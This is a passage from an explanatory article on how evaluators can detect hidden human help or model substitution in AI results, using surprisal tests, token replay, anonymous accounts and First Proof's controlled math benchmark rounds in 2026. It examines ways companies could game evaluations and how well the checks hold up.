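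Experiments confirm that these tests can miss substitutions when only some of the answers are replaced. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a full Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When 20% came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service using only the full model. Compression changes a model's answers only slightly, and a person's rewriting would probably be easier to detect. But when Mei and colleagues replaced 10% of 200 short answers with a different model's, adapted versions of Gao's test and of a second test detected none of the substitutions in the main comparisons, where the researchers had set the thresholds high enough to let honest variations pass.

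Their own method runs the claimed model over each answer separately and measures each token's surprisal, which is higher the less likely the model was to choose that token. An answer counts as atypical if its total surprisal is more than three standard deviations above the level expected from the model's own choices. With 10% of 200 answers replaced, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. In one case where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it detected the substitution in longer answers at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes.

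A person could still edit a few answers without being caught by this method, because services without human editing also produce some atypical answers. The method allowed between five and eight atypical answers in 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers, so a provider that rewrote three could pass even if all three were atypical.

A small correction to a long answer may not stand out. Suppose the surprise of each token typically varies by 1 unit around its expected value. Over 400 tokens, the total typically varies by about √400, or 20 units, and an answer counts as atypical only if it is more than three times that, or 60 units, above the expected total. Correcting one sign in a proof might add 10 units. Choosing the best of several model answers would be even harder to detect, because the model wrote the chosen answer. The scores may still help an evaluator decide which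 answers to examine by hand.

### Replaying an answer token by token

A stricter check uses the random numbers behind the model's choices. The model scores each candidate for the next token. In one common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. The same model, question, settings and seed should therefore produce the same answer. An evaluator who has a copy of the model can choose the seed, repeat the run and compare the two answers.

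In practice, two identical runs often differ because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would work out (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its design, the software and how many customers' requests it is processing together. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the models, always taking the top-scoring token, and never got an exact match between a service and their own copy.

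*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving the reference model both the question and the provider's finished answer. At each position, the method calculates which token the reference model would have picked after the provider's earlier tokens, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Over 98% of tokens matched when the provider had run the model correctly.

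Where the tokens differ, the method measures how much lower the provider's token scored than the reference model's choice. For example, if the reference model gives "seven" a total of 12.4 and "eight" a total of 12.3 after the random numbers are added, rounding could easily explain an answer of "eight". Rounding is a much less likely explanation for an answer of "six", with a total of 4.0. Karvonen and colleagues determined how much difference to tolerate by running the correct model on different chips and software. Their method could reliably distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original using about 300 tokens of output.

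This kind of check could in principle detect more than live answering. When the evaluator chooses the seed, the reference model would give practically only one answer, so a provider that sent the best of five attempts would usually produce a mismatch. A secret hint or a retrained model would change the scores and probably some of the tokens.

But the method works much better on batches of text than on single answers. In the experiment that most resembles scattered human edits, the researchers replaced 1% of tokens with random picks from the model's top candidates. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not detect the replacements when the picks came from the top two candidates, but a version that counted only rare, large gaps did, given 10,000 tokens.

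Honest runs also sometimes produce large gaps. When the same model ran on a different type of chip, about one token in 10,000 fell more than 6.5 points behind the reference model's choice. If such gaps occur independently, roughly a quarter of honest 3,000-token proofs would contain at least one. A single suspicious token is therefore weak evidence that a person changed the proof.

In some related methods, the provider sends a compact record of the model's internal calculations, called an activation fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run it through the model and send a valid fingerprint. A proof written by a mathematician would therefore pass. Replaying the answer with a known seed avoids this problem because it checks whether the model would have chosen the same tokens.

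The evaluator can replay randomly sampled answers only if the provider accepts the evaluator's seed and reveals how its software uses the seed. Otherwise the evaluator can replay only answers produced at temperature zero, where the model always picks the top-scoring token. A dishonest provider could run the correct model just for those requests.

### Closed models

Replaying an answer requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. OpenAI could check its own service this way, but an outside evaluator can't. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for a copy of the weights, but they are still far too slow for large models. A two-sample test needs only trusted samples, which an evaluator can try to get from an anonymous account, another host or the same service at an earlier date.

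#### Anonymous accounts

Artificial Analysis checks models through anonymous accounts partly because a company may give testers a private connection, and the model behind it may differ from the public one, co-founder Micah Hill-Smith explained in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). The companies know about these checks. He said none had objected, because they all want to believe that their competitors can't manipulate the results.

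An evaluator could use the anonymous account's answers as the reference sample. If the known account's answers closely matched them, that would be good evidence that staff were not writing many of the known account's answers live, since they could hardly do the same for every customer. A close match would also count against a special model for the known account. It would not be evidence against patching, which can change the answers that both accounts receive.

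Modest help could also go unnoticed. Suppose the known account scores 70% and the anonymous one 65%, each on 400 questions of the same difficulty. A gap of at least five points would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the evaluator would need many more questions to be confident that the known account got better treatment.

#### The same model on another company's machines

Some closed models are available from more than one company. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud service sells access to OpenAI's models. If the answers from both companies match, any hidden intervention probably involved people at both companies or a change to the model before it reached them.

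However, honest hosts of the same model often produce measurably different outputs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked services to produce random numbers and strings, because each model favors different ones. They compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found detectable differences in 14, which they attributed to compression and differences in low-level software. A mismatch between two hosts is therefore very weak evidence of human intervention.

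A match on random numbers would not rule out human intervention in a set of mathematics proofs, because staff would have no reason to interfere with the random numbers. The evaluator has to compare answers to the real test questions, which means showing those questions to a second company.

#### Repeated tests over time

An evaluator can also compare a service's answers with its earlier ones to detect changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely output. Even a small change to the model can break the tie. The method needs only the returned text and costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones. Some services also return the probability of each token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can use these probabilities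 to detect a single step of further training.

Checks like these, run before and after each round of an evaluation, could reveal that someone had changed the model in between. With them, Gary Smith might have learned in March 2022 that he was talking to a different GPT-3 on the second day. But they can't distinguish patching from a routine update. They could also miss a filter or extra instruction that affects only the evaluator's old questions, since the answers to the monitoring prompts would stay the same. To catch that, the evaluator would have to compare the model's answers to the old questions with its answers to new ones of the same kind.

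## Why are rare, slow and expensive systems the hardest to check?

Most checks for hidden human intervention need many answers, and an outsider may get only a few from a system that is unreleased, slow or expensive. The company's staff also have more time to work on each answer. The table compares a chat model that anyone can use with a research system that only its maker can start and that takes two days per problem.

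| What an evaluator might try | Public chat model | Unreleased two-day system |
|---|---|---|
| Send thousands of new questions with a short deadline | Quick and fairly cheap | Impossible, because the system itself needs two days |
| Ask the same question again | Easy | Each repeat takes two more days and costs as much as the first |
| Ask from an anonymous account | Easy | No outsider has an account |
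| Compare answers from different months | Possible while the version stays available | The company may have changed or retired the system after one run |
| Have somebody else reproduce the result | Anyone can try | Only the company can try |

Some systems already run for this long. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, reports that dots studio, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, says a single attempt at a very long task takes more than ten hours. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to a mathematics problem. Sixty runs of that length would take 220 days one after another, and running them in parallel would save time without reducing the cost.

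An evaluator who can repeat a test only once learns little from the result. Suppose a company's staff say that their system solves a certain problem half the time, but it actually succeeds one time in ten and somebody picked out the good attempt. A single rerun has a 90% chance of failing if the true rate is one in ten, but it also has a 50% chance of failing if the company's figure is correct. Five failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, because they have a 59% chance of happening in the first case and a 3% chance in the second. At 88 hours a run, five runs would take more than 18 days. The evaluator would also have to finish before anybody published a solution that the system could look up.

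### Auditing a handful of answers

An audit can miss human intervention if it covers too few answers, even if it always detects whether a person touched the answers it examines, which no real audit can do. If people touched 5% of a large set, each answer picked at random has a 95% chance of being untouched, so the chance that *m* picks miss every touched answer is about 0.95^*m*. That chance is 60% with ten picks and 5% with 60. If people touched only 1% of the answers, the auditor would need about 300 picks to bring it down to 5%.

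A slow system may produce only ten answers in the whole test. If a person touched one of them and the auditor can examine three, the auditor has a 70% chance of missing it (9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8). Examining nine would still leave a 10% chance, so an auditor who wants to be 95% sure of finding it has to examine all ten. If, more realistically, the audit recognises a touched answer only half the time, examining three would miss it 85% of the time.

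Each answer also counts for more in a small test, so a short test of a slow system is easier to distort as well as harder to audit. Correcting one wrong answer raises the score by 0.05 percentage points on a 2,000-question test and by 10 points on a ten-question test.

The auditor can improve these odds by starting with the hardest problems that the system got right, since staff have little reason to help with easy ones. It would be sensible to also pick one or two others at random, so that staff can't be sure which answers will go unchecked. The auditor should reveal these choices only after all the answers are in.

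### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems. Each model scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Neither company had released its model, so nobody else could test the models on the same problems.

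OpenAI had not officially entered the Olympiad, according to The Independent. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs, which are online.

Google's result had more support from the organisers. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed the score and said the graders had found Google's solutions clear and precise. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the results "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators and experts". Coordinators are the mathematicians who decide the contestants' marks.

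One of the coordinators was unhappy with how the AI companies sought marks for their scripts. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Coordinators normally use a confidential marking scheme and consult the teams' leaders and one another. The coordinator also wrote that no formal agreement governed the AI companies' participation. Another post about the event, *IMO 2025* (2025), called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation at best. That seems too harsh on Google, whose score Dolinar publicly confirmed, but the marking may well have been less careful than it was for the students.

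Better marking would not have shown who wrote the proofs. The coordinators received finished scripts, and a correct script deserves full marks whether a model wrote all of it or a person repaired the last page. Dolinar said in his statement in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisers could not rule out human involvement, and could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

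#### Could people have helped?

People could certainly have helped with these problems. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher than the two models, including five with perfect scores. At least two of the three people on OpenAI's team had competed in mathematics contests. The five problems that the models solved were fairly easy by the Olympiad's standards, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). A former medallist on either company's staff could probably have fixed a faulty proof within the time limit.

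The proofs contain some evidence that people did not write them from scratch. In the first problem, a person who pictures the triangle can reduce the general case to a small one in a single sentence. Both models took paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to their poor spatial intuition. Someone secretly writing the answers would probably have used the short argument. OpenAI's proofs were also written in a clipped style, like a model's working notes. But the algebra could have been just as long if a person had given the model a hint or chosen among its attempts.

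Neither model solved the sixth problem, though five students earned perfect scores. One might expect a company that had experts write its answers to supply that one too. This is weak evidence against human help, because the problem was exceptionally hard and a perfect score would have attracted more suspicion.

The results were also plausible given what other models could do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the hardest of the five problems when given four tries and came close on two others. A year later, the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four leading models and reported that all scored 42 out of 42. So the 2025 models were probably capable of what their makers claimed. This is only indirect evidence about the 2025 runs, as it was for Deep Blue when later chess programs found its disputed move.

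#### What a single submission leaves out

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former Olympiad gold medallist, responded to the results by pointing out that what AI can do depends on how people test it. Emily Riehl, who reports his remark in Scientific American, gives the example that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. She compares this to students who work separately and hand in only the group's best solution, which would probably score higher than a typical student's.

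Each company could submit only one solution per problem, but that solution may have been chosen from a hundred attempts. The graders would have received the same solution whether software or an employee chose it. To avoid this uncertainty, *IMO 2025* proposed that someone outside the AI companies set and publish the conditions of the test.

### The rules in 2026

The arrangements seem to have been stricter in 2026, although the fullest account comes from Xiaohongshu, one of the entrants. Xiaohongshu and Huawei, both Chinese companies, announced perfect scores. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu told AFP that the rules "strictly prohibited" any human intervention and that the Olympiad's organisers graded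 the solutions.

A clear ban is an improvement, because a company that broke it couldn't claim that the rules were vague. But Xiaohongshu did not describe any way to enforce its ban. A time limit does little to prevent human help, since the setters choose problems that talented teenagers can solve in an afternoon. The items listed on the IMO's news page for May to July 2026 don't mention AI entries. One of them, IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026), describes OpenAI as a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association. There is no sign that sponsorship affected the marking of any AI entry, but an independent referee would ideally have no such tie.

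Outsiders can't rerun Xiaohongshu's winning system either. The company published the weights of dots3-note Preview in August, but a different branch of that model got the perfect score. Van Weelie explains that this branch ran inside an internal harness that wrote proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Anyone who gets a lower score with the public weights won't know whether the harness, the different branch or a person made the difference.

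The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a separate contest, had a track for AI models in 2026 with published rules. IOAI's *AI Model Track* states that participation was fully remote, so the organisers did not need to see the entrants' machines or staff. Each participating organisation could also nominate a member of the track's jury, subject to approval. Even with written rules, remote organisers still have to take a company's word that it complied.

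### A correct proof can have any author

Computer-checked proofs have removed most of the doubt about whether a mathematical result is right. The mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The program doesn't need any information about where the steps came from. Riehl imagines receiving a proof by letter from a stranger. If it were written in such a language, software could check the logic, and she would need to understand only the statement of the theorem. She would then know that the theorem was true, but not whether the stranger had thought of the proof or copied it from a neighbour.

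In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation also matches it smoothly. The model constructed a space that matches the sphere under continuous deformation but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof uses only the standard axioms and contains no steps that the checker had to take on trust. Lean would have accepted the same file from a human topologist, so the check can't rule out human help with the proof.

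Some of the ideas certainly came from people, but this wasn't hidden. The papers give two proofs. One follows a research programme that Kim Morrison helped develop, as Morrison explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). It uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in published work. The Lean proof follows the other proof's approach. Every mathematician builds on published mathematics, so doing the same doesn't count against the model.

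It would be different if an OpenAI employee had told the model during the run that lasagna modules were the right tool, because that hint might have saved it weeks of fruitless work. There is no evidence that anybody did this, but neither the papers nor the Lean file could show whether it happened. Checking would require the instructions to the model and the record of its run.

#### Google's openly guided proof

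Google DeepMind disclosed that an important result from the same week had human guidance. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and an object called the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. Cogentic, a team of AI agents that runs on an internal version of Gemini 4, has proved one of these predictions, that the average size of one part of the class group, the 5-torsion, is exactly 2 for a large family of number systems.

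The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work and also used a second AI agent, Aletheia 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Pagano knows the field well; Faisal notes that he took his doctorate under Lenstra. Google disclosed his role, so it was not hidden human intervention.

But "guidance" covers a wide range of help. Pagano might have only chosen the problem and told the agents to continue whenever they stopped, or he might have recognised the one promising idea among fifty bad ones. Google credits the system with both the initial discovery and the later advances, which suggests that he did not supply the main argument. An outsider would need to read his messages to the agents to judge how much he contributed.

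A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers by Cogentic. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that they involved no human beyond the initial prompt. A reader could not tell from the mathematics alone which papers had a human guide. The phrase "the initial prompt" is also vague, since it could mean one sentence stating the problem or ten pages outlining a proof. Still, Google named Pagano even though it had an obvious reason to present its more impressive result as the work of AI alone, which makes its statement about the other six somewhat more believable.

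### Results that experts could not supply on demand

The usual reply to suspicions about such results, that no company could have hired people to produce them, is often a good one. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the result for 3-torsion in 1971, but for the next 55 years nobody proved it for the next prime, 5. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, dates the best partial result to 2000. If the world's number theorists could not prove it in decades, Google could not have got the proof by secretly hiring a few of them.

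It could in theory have bought a finished proof from somebody who had found one privately. But that person would have had to give up credit for one of the best results of their career and keep quiet about it. The same reasoning applies to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which was at least as famous.

The argument is weak for the 2025 Olympiad, because many people can solve Olympiad problems. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, another former gold medallist, as recalling that he arrived at Cambridge "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". A company can hire dozens of people as good at contest problems as he was then, but nobody it could hire is known to be able to settle a conjecture that the whole field has failed to settle.

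A large number of results can also make secret human authorship implausible, even when no single result would. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported a "deluge" of 377 proofs from OpenAI. If an expert could have written each proof in a month, which would be fast for research mathematics, the whole set would have taken one expert about 31 years, or roughly 63 experts six months. If each of those 63 had an independent 5% chance per year of revealing the secret, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance of a leak within a year would be 96%.

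#### What the argument leaves open

An expert who can't prove a theorem may still help a model prove it. In the case of the Cohen–Lenstra result, Pagano and his colleagues had not proved the conjecture without the agents, but Pagano was involved in the agents' work. If Google had kept his role secret, somebody could have wrongly cited the 42 years of failure as proof that no human was involved. A problem's difficulty is good evidence that people did not write the whole solution, but it does little to show that nobody gave the model a hint.

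It also doesn't rule out selection. If OpenAI's model produced its 377 proofs from 400 problems, it succeeded 94% of the time, but if it tried 40,000 problems and people picked out the successes, the rate was below 1%. The 377 theorems would be true in both cases, but a customer with one problem to solve would be much less likely to get a proof in the second.

Who chooses the problem also matters. OpenAI and Google chose which results to announce and when, so their staff could have worked on a problem for as long as they liked beforehand. This extra time matters most for obscure problems, which may have stayed open only because nobody had spent a month on them. It makes little difference for a famous conjecture, since outsiders had been working on it for decades too. The argument against hidden human help is strongest when an outsider picks hard problems in several fields, reveals them at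 the last moment and sets a deadline too short for specialists to solve them. First Proof tries to create these conditions.

A famous theorem also has little bearing on a company's safety tests, where an employee could rewrite two answers without any mathematical talent.

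## What happens when evaluators run the test themselves?

When evaluators run a test themselves, the people who built the AI system can no longer steer it or choose among its runs without being noticed. The company whose model the system calls could still intervene, because every question passes through its machines. In First Proof, participants ran their own systems in February 2026, and the organisers ran all the systems in the benchmark rounds that followed.

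### The first round, February 2026

First Proof's organisers published ten problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of roughly five pages or less, and gave everyone a week to try them. They enforced no rules about how people used AI and did not grade the answers. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that ten questions were too few for a benchmark, although First Proof later called a second set of ten a benchmark.

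In the organisers' trials beforehand, the best public models proved two of the ten statements. During the week, amateurs and professional mathematicians built networks of models that checked one another's work for mistakes, but these solved only one more. OpenAI and Google did much better with systems that outsiders could not use. According to Scientific American, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google's mathematics agent, Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together, the two companies solved about eight of the ten problems.

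The gap between eight and three could come from better models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. It is a little smaller than it sounds, because eight is two companies' combined total and neither solved more than six.

The difficulty of the problems does little to rule out human help. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in the one week that participants had.

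#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. James R. Lee, a researcher there, said he first tried it on the problems over a weekend, when it solved the ninth and tenth. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including the sixth and, two days later, the fourth.

Besides suggesting strategies to retry, OpenAI's staff sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify part of a proof after experts had commented on it. They also set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to check and polish the proofs. For some problems, a person chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called the work a "fast sprint" and said its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation would need.

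Suggesting a strategy or choosing among attempts could turn a failure into a success. The effect of the expert comments is harder to judge. OpenAI said they were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify, but a model asked to clarify a particular step also learns that somebody doubts that step, and may then replace a wrong argument with a right one. The experts could be wrong too. OpenAI at first thought its second proof was probably correct and later decided that it was wrong.

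OpenAI also published prompts that "aim to simulate" its staff's exchanges with the model. These are illustrations, so a reader would need the original transcripts to find out what kind of help the model had with each of the five proofs. It is fairest to say that a model and some OpenAI staff together produced about five correct proofs in a week.

*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this human input "strictly against the rules of the project". The input departed from the organisers' aim of testing AI without an expert's help, but they had not enforced any rules.

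#### Google's account

Google's team, which said that nobody had intervened, also explained how Aletheia works in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). A researcher states a problem in ordinary language, and Google's Gemini Deep Think model drafts a solution. The agent then checks and corrects the draft as many times as necessary. It can search the web for published theorems and use other software for calculations. A person has nothing to do after stating the problem, so Google's statement is plausible.

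Google's claim that Aletheia worked without human help leaves open how many attempts it made. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two Aletheia answers to the seventh problem and classes one as invalid and the other as valid. Counting that problem as solved therefore means counting the better of two answers. This is consistent with Google's claim, since a system can produce two answers without human help, but the score would mean something different if every entrant had been limited to one.

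The organisers could not check either account. Harvard FAS reports that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself and how much mathematicians had guided it.

### The second round, May and June 2026

For the next round the organisers decided to run every system themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that this was the only way to have "total clarity about prompts and human interaction".

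The evaluators first collected problems from other mathematicians. The contributors promised not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except in trials under zero data retention, and not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September. Before the test, each contributor also wrote down how hard the problem had been to solve.

An entrant had to supply a program that called publicly available models through an API. The program received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction. It could use any number of tokens but had to log them, and the entrant had to let First Proof publish the code, logs and answers.

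First Proof tested the systems between May 28 and June 1. For each system, it rented a new machine from Amazon's cloud service, copied the program and the problems onto it, started the run, collected the results and shut the machine down. The program could send requests over the internet to reach the models and fetch research papers. The machine accepted incoming connections only from First Proof's operator, so nobody on the entrant's team could log in during the run and type a hint.

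Thirty specialists then received the solutions, labeled with randomly assigned animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees judged each solution. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Referees could count a gap in a proof as a minor revision only if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it without a second check.

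| System | Main model | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, without a harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | 5.8 hours |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical issue left ProofCouncil without an answer to the sixth problem. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed. For two others, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

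ProofCouncil did best, with six correct answers, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on a Nature article. UCLA's system came second, OpenAI's third and Princeton's fourth. First Proof's October figures imply slightly different June scores, seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

#### What June suggests about February

Given these results, better models are a likely explanation for much of the gap in February. By June, a public model that the organisers ran themselves could solve about five of ten research problems, as many as OpenAI's internal model had solved with human help less than four months earlier. The June problems were probably no easier, since their proofs could run to eight pages instead of five and the organisers had first tried them on several strong models.

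A harness seems to matter less. ProofCouncil solved one or two more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, and the public's harnesses added one problem in February. A company's internal harness may be better, but it would have to be much better to raise a score from two to five or six by itself.

This is only indirect evidence, because the two sets of problems were different. It shows that OpenAI and Google didn't need secret human help to get their February scores, but it can't rule out that they had some.

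### Why autonomy was only "near-guaranteed"

First Proof's rating includes the word "near" because the models still ran on the companies' own computers. The table below shows which routes were closed and which stayed open. It is an inference from the published procedure and does not come from First Proof. Nobody has reported that any open route was used.

| Possible intervention | Could it have happened in June? |
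|---|---|
| A team types hints into its harness during the run | Practically excluded, because only First Proof's operator could connect to the machine |
| A team submits the best of several runs | Excluded by First Proof's single run of each system |
| A model company writes a complete proof | Impractical for the hardest problems, possible for an easier one |
| A model company edits an answer or inserts a hint | Possible |
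| A model company runs a question several times and returns the best answer | Possible |
| A model company gives the test accounts a stronger model | Possible, because entrants supplied the keys and the company could know whose they were |
| A model company studies the questions from one run before a later one | Possible for a few days |

A team could also have had its harness secretly send each problem to a server where a mathematician was waiting. This would have been reckless, because First Proof published the code and anyone could search it for the server's address.

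The last row of the table matters because three of the four systems relied on OpenAI's model. Each system had one attempt, but OpenAI's computers received the same ten problems from all three. If the runs started at different times, OpenAI staff who saw the problems in the first run could have prepared for the next. They could have found the problems in OpenAI's records, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available with zero data retention.

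Speed is good evidence against a human author for some of the answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's logged answers to nine problems took 5.8 hours in total, an average of about 39 minutes each. A person is unlikely to have written a proof that quickly for a problem that took its authors four to five weeks. The tenth answer came from a separate retry, and First Proof did not record how long that took.

Other problems were much easier. The seventh was to determine whether a newly defined space is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point. The authors spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property that would have suggested it was. When they looked for a counterexample instead, they found one immediately. A hint as short as "try to disprove it" would have saved them most of that work. An employee could insert such a hint in seconds without having a proof, and a good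 guess might be enough.

Two failures are weak evidence that nobody gave hints of this kind. On the first problem, Princeton's system tried to prove that the answer was negative when it was positive. On the third, ProofCouncil missed what the problem's authors considered their main idea, a connection to a known conjecture. One would expect such failures from unaided software, but a company's staff might have missed the same things.

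The logs would not reveal human intervention either, because they record only what the harness sent and received. If an OpenAI employee edited an answer before it was returned, it would look like any other in the logs.

First Proof could close part of this gap cheaply by using its own API keys instead of the entrants' and running ChatGPT a second time from an account with no known connection to the project. In June, the second run would have added about $117 to the cost. But with ten problems, the comparison would reveal only very large differences. If the known account solved seven and the anonymous one four, a difference that large in the known account's favour would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

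### Keeping the problems secret

Zero data retention protected the problems before the test. Between April 23 and 30, the authors tried their candidate problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, to check whether a model could understand each question and whether a standard method or a closely related published proof would answer it. The organisers dropped two candidates. One followed immediately from a published result, and the other was withdrawn by its author after a model found a reference that quickly led to the answer. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems.

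The main test began four to five weeks after these trials. If the companies had kept the questions, their staff could have worked on them for that long, which is about the time the people who wrote the fifth problem needed to solve it. The 24-hour limit would then have been much weaker evidence against human help, so the argument from speed partly depends on the companies' promise to delete the questions.

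The trials also affected the systems' chances of success. Princeton's harness used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems. The organisers had not screened the problems against ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in the same way. The difference may be small, since they discarded only two problems, but it is a reason not to treat the results as a fair contest between Google and OpenAI.

### What a public-models rule leaves out

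The organisers accepted only models that were publicly available at the time of the test. This let other people try the same systems, but it excluded the systems whose results had prompted the second round. 王 reports that Google's Aletheia was ineligible. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers also turned down offers to test the most advanced internal AI model. As a result, nobody has publicly rerun February's internal systems under independent control.

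The most striking claims often concern models that outsiders can't run. On October 6, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results from one such model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results and reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, or about 6% if only complete solutions count. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the other 362, readers can check the mathematics but not what people told the model.

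In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom address the same difficulty by having evaluators run the models themselves. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and that the extent of human guidance is often unclear. The benchmark has 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026, that a model has to settle in Lean. The evaluators fix the list in advance, run every model in the same published harness with a budget of $300 per problem, and report failures as well as successes. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

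This design removes guidance by whoever operates the harness. The provider's staff probably could not have supplied whole proofs either, since none were known. As in First Proof's June test, they could still have given a hint, and the method works only for models that the evaluators can access.

### The third round, August to October 2026

For its third round, First Proof kept the main parts of its procedure: open-source harnesses, public models and one attempt per question. It now allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A bad answer could receive a negative score, so that submitting nothing could be better than submitting a doubtful answer.

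The organisers tested five systems between October 2 and 5. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models that each one used.

| System | Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | — |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | — |
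| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The press release on the results gives totals for only three of the five systems, but First Proof's chart of the scores shows that Siege left some problems unanswered. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more than in June, and the cost of running OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36.

Negative scoring creates another way for people to help, because an employee who can recognise a bad proof could improve the score by withholding it, even without knowing how to fix it. Siege's missing answers are not evidence of this, since the scoring rewards declining when unsure. But the results would look the same whether the harness declined by itself or a person deleted weak answers.

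Humans could still have intervened through the model companies, because every system except Humanize, which used a self-hosted model, relied on those companies' machines. OpenAI's models again served three of the systems, and Anthropic now supplied both a harness and the model behind it.

Humanize was the system least exposed to hidden intervention, but First Proof reports that the referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. It was therefore at least ten months behind on this kind of mathematics. One harness with one open model is a small sample, though, and a better harness might have narrowed the gap. First Proof plans to test open and closed systems separately in January 2027.

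### Running the whole system offline

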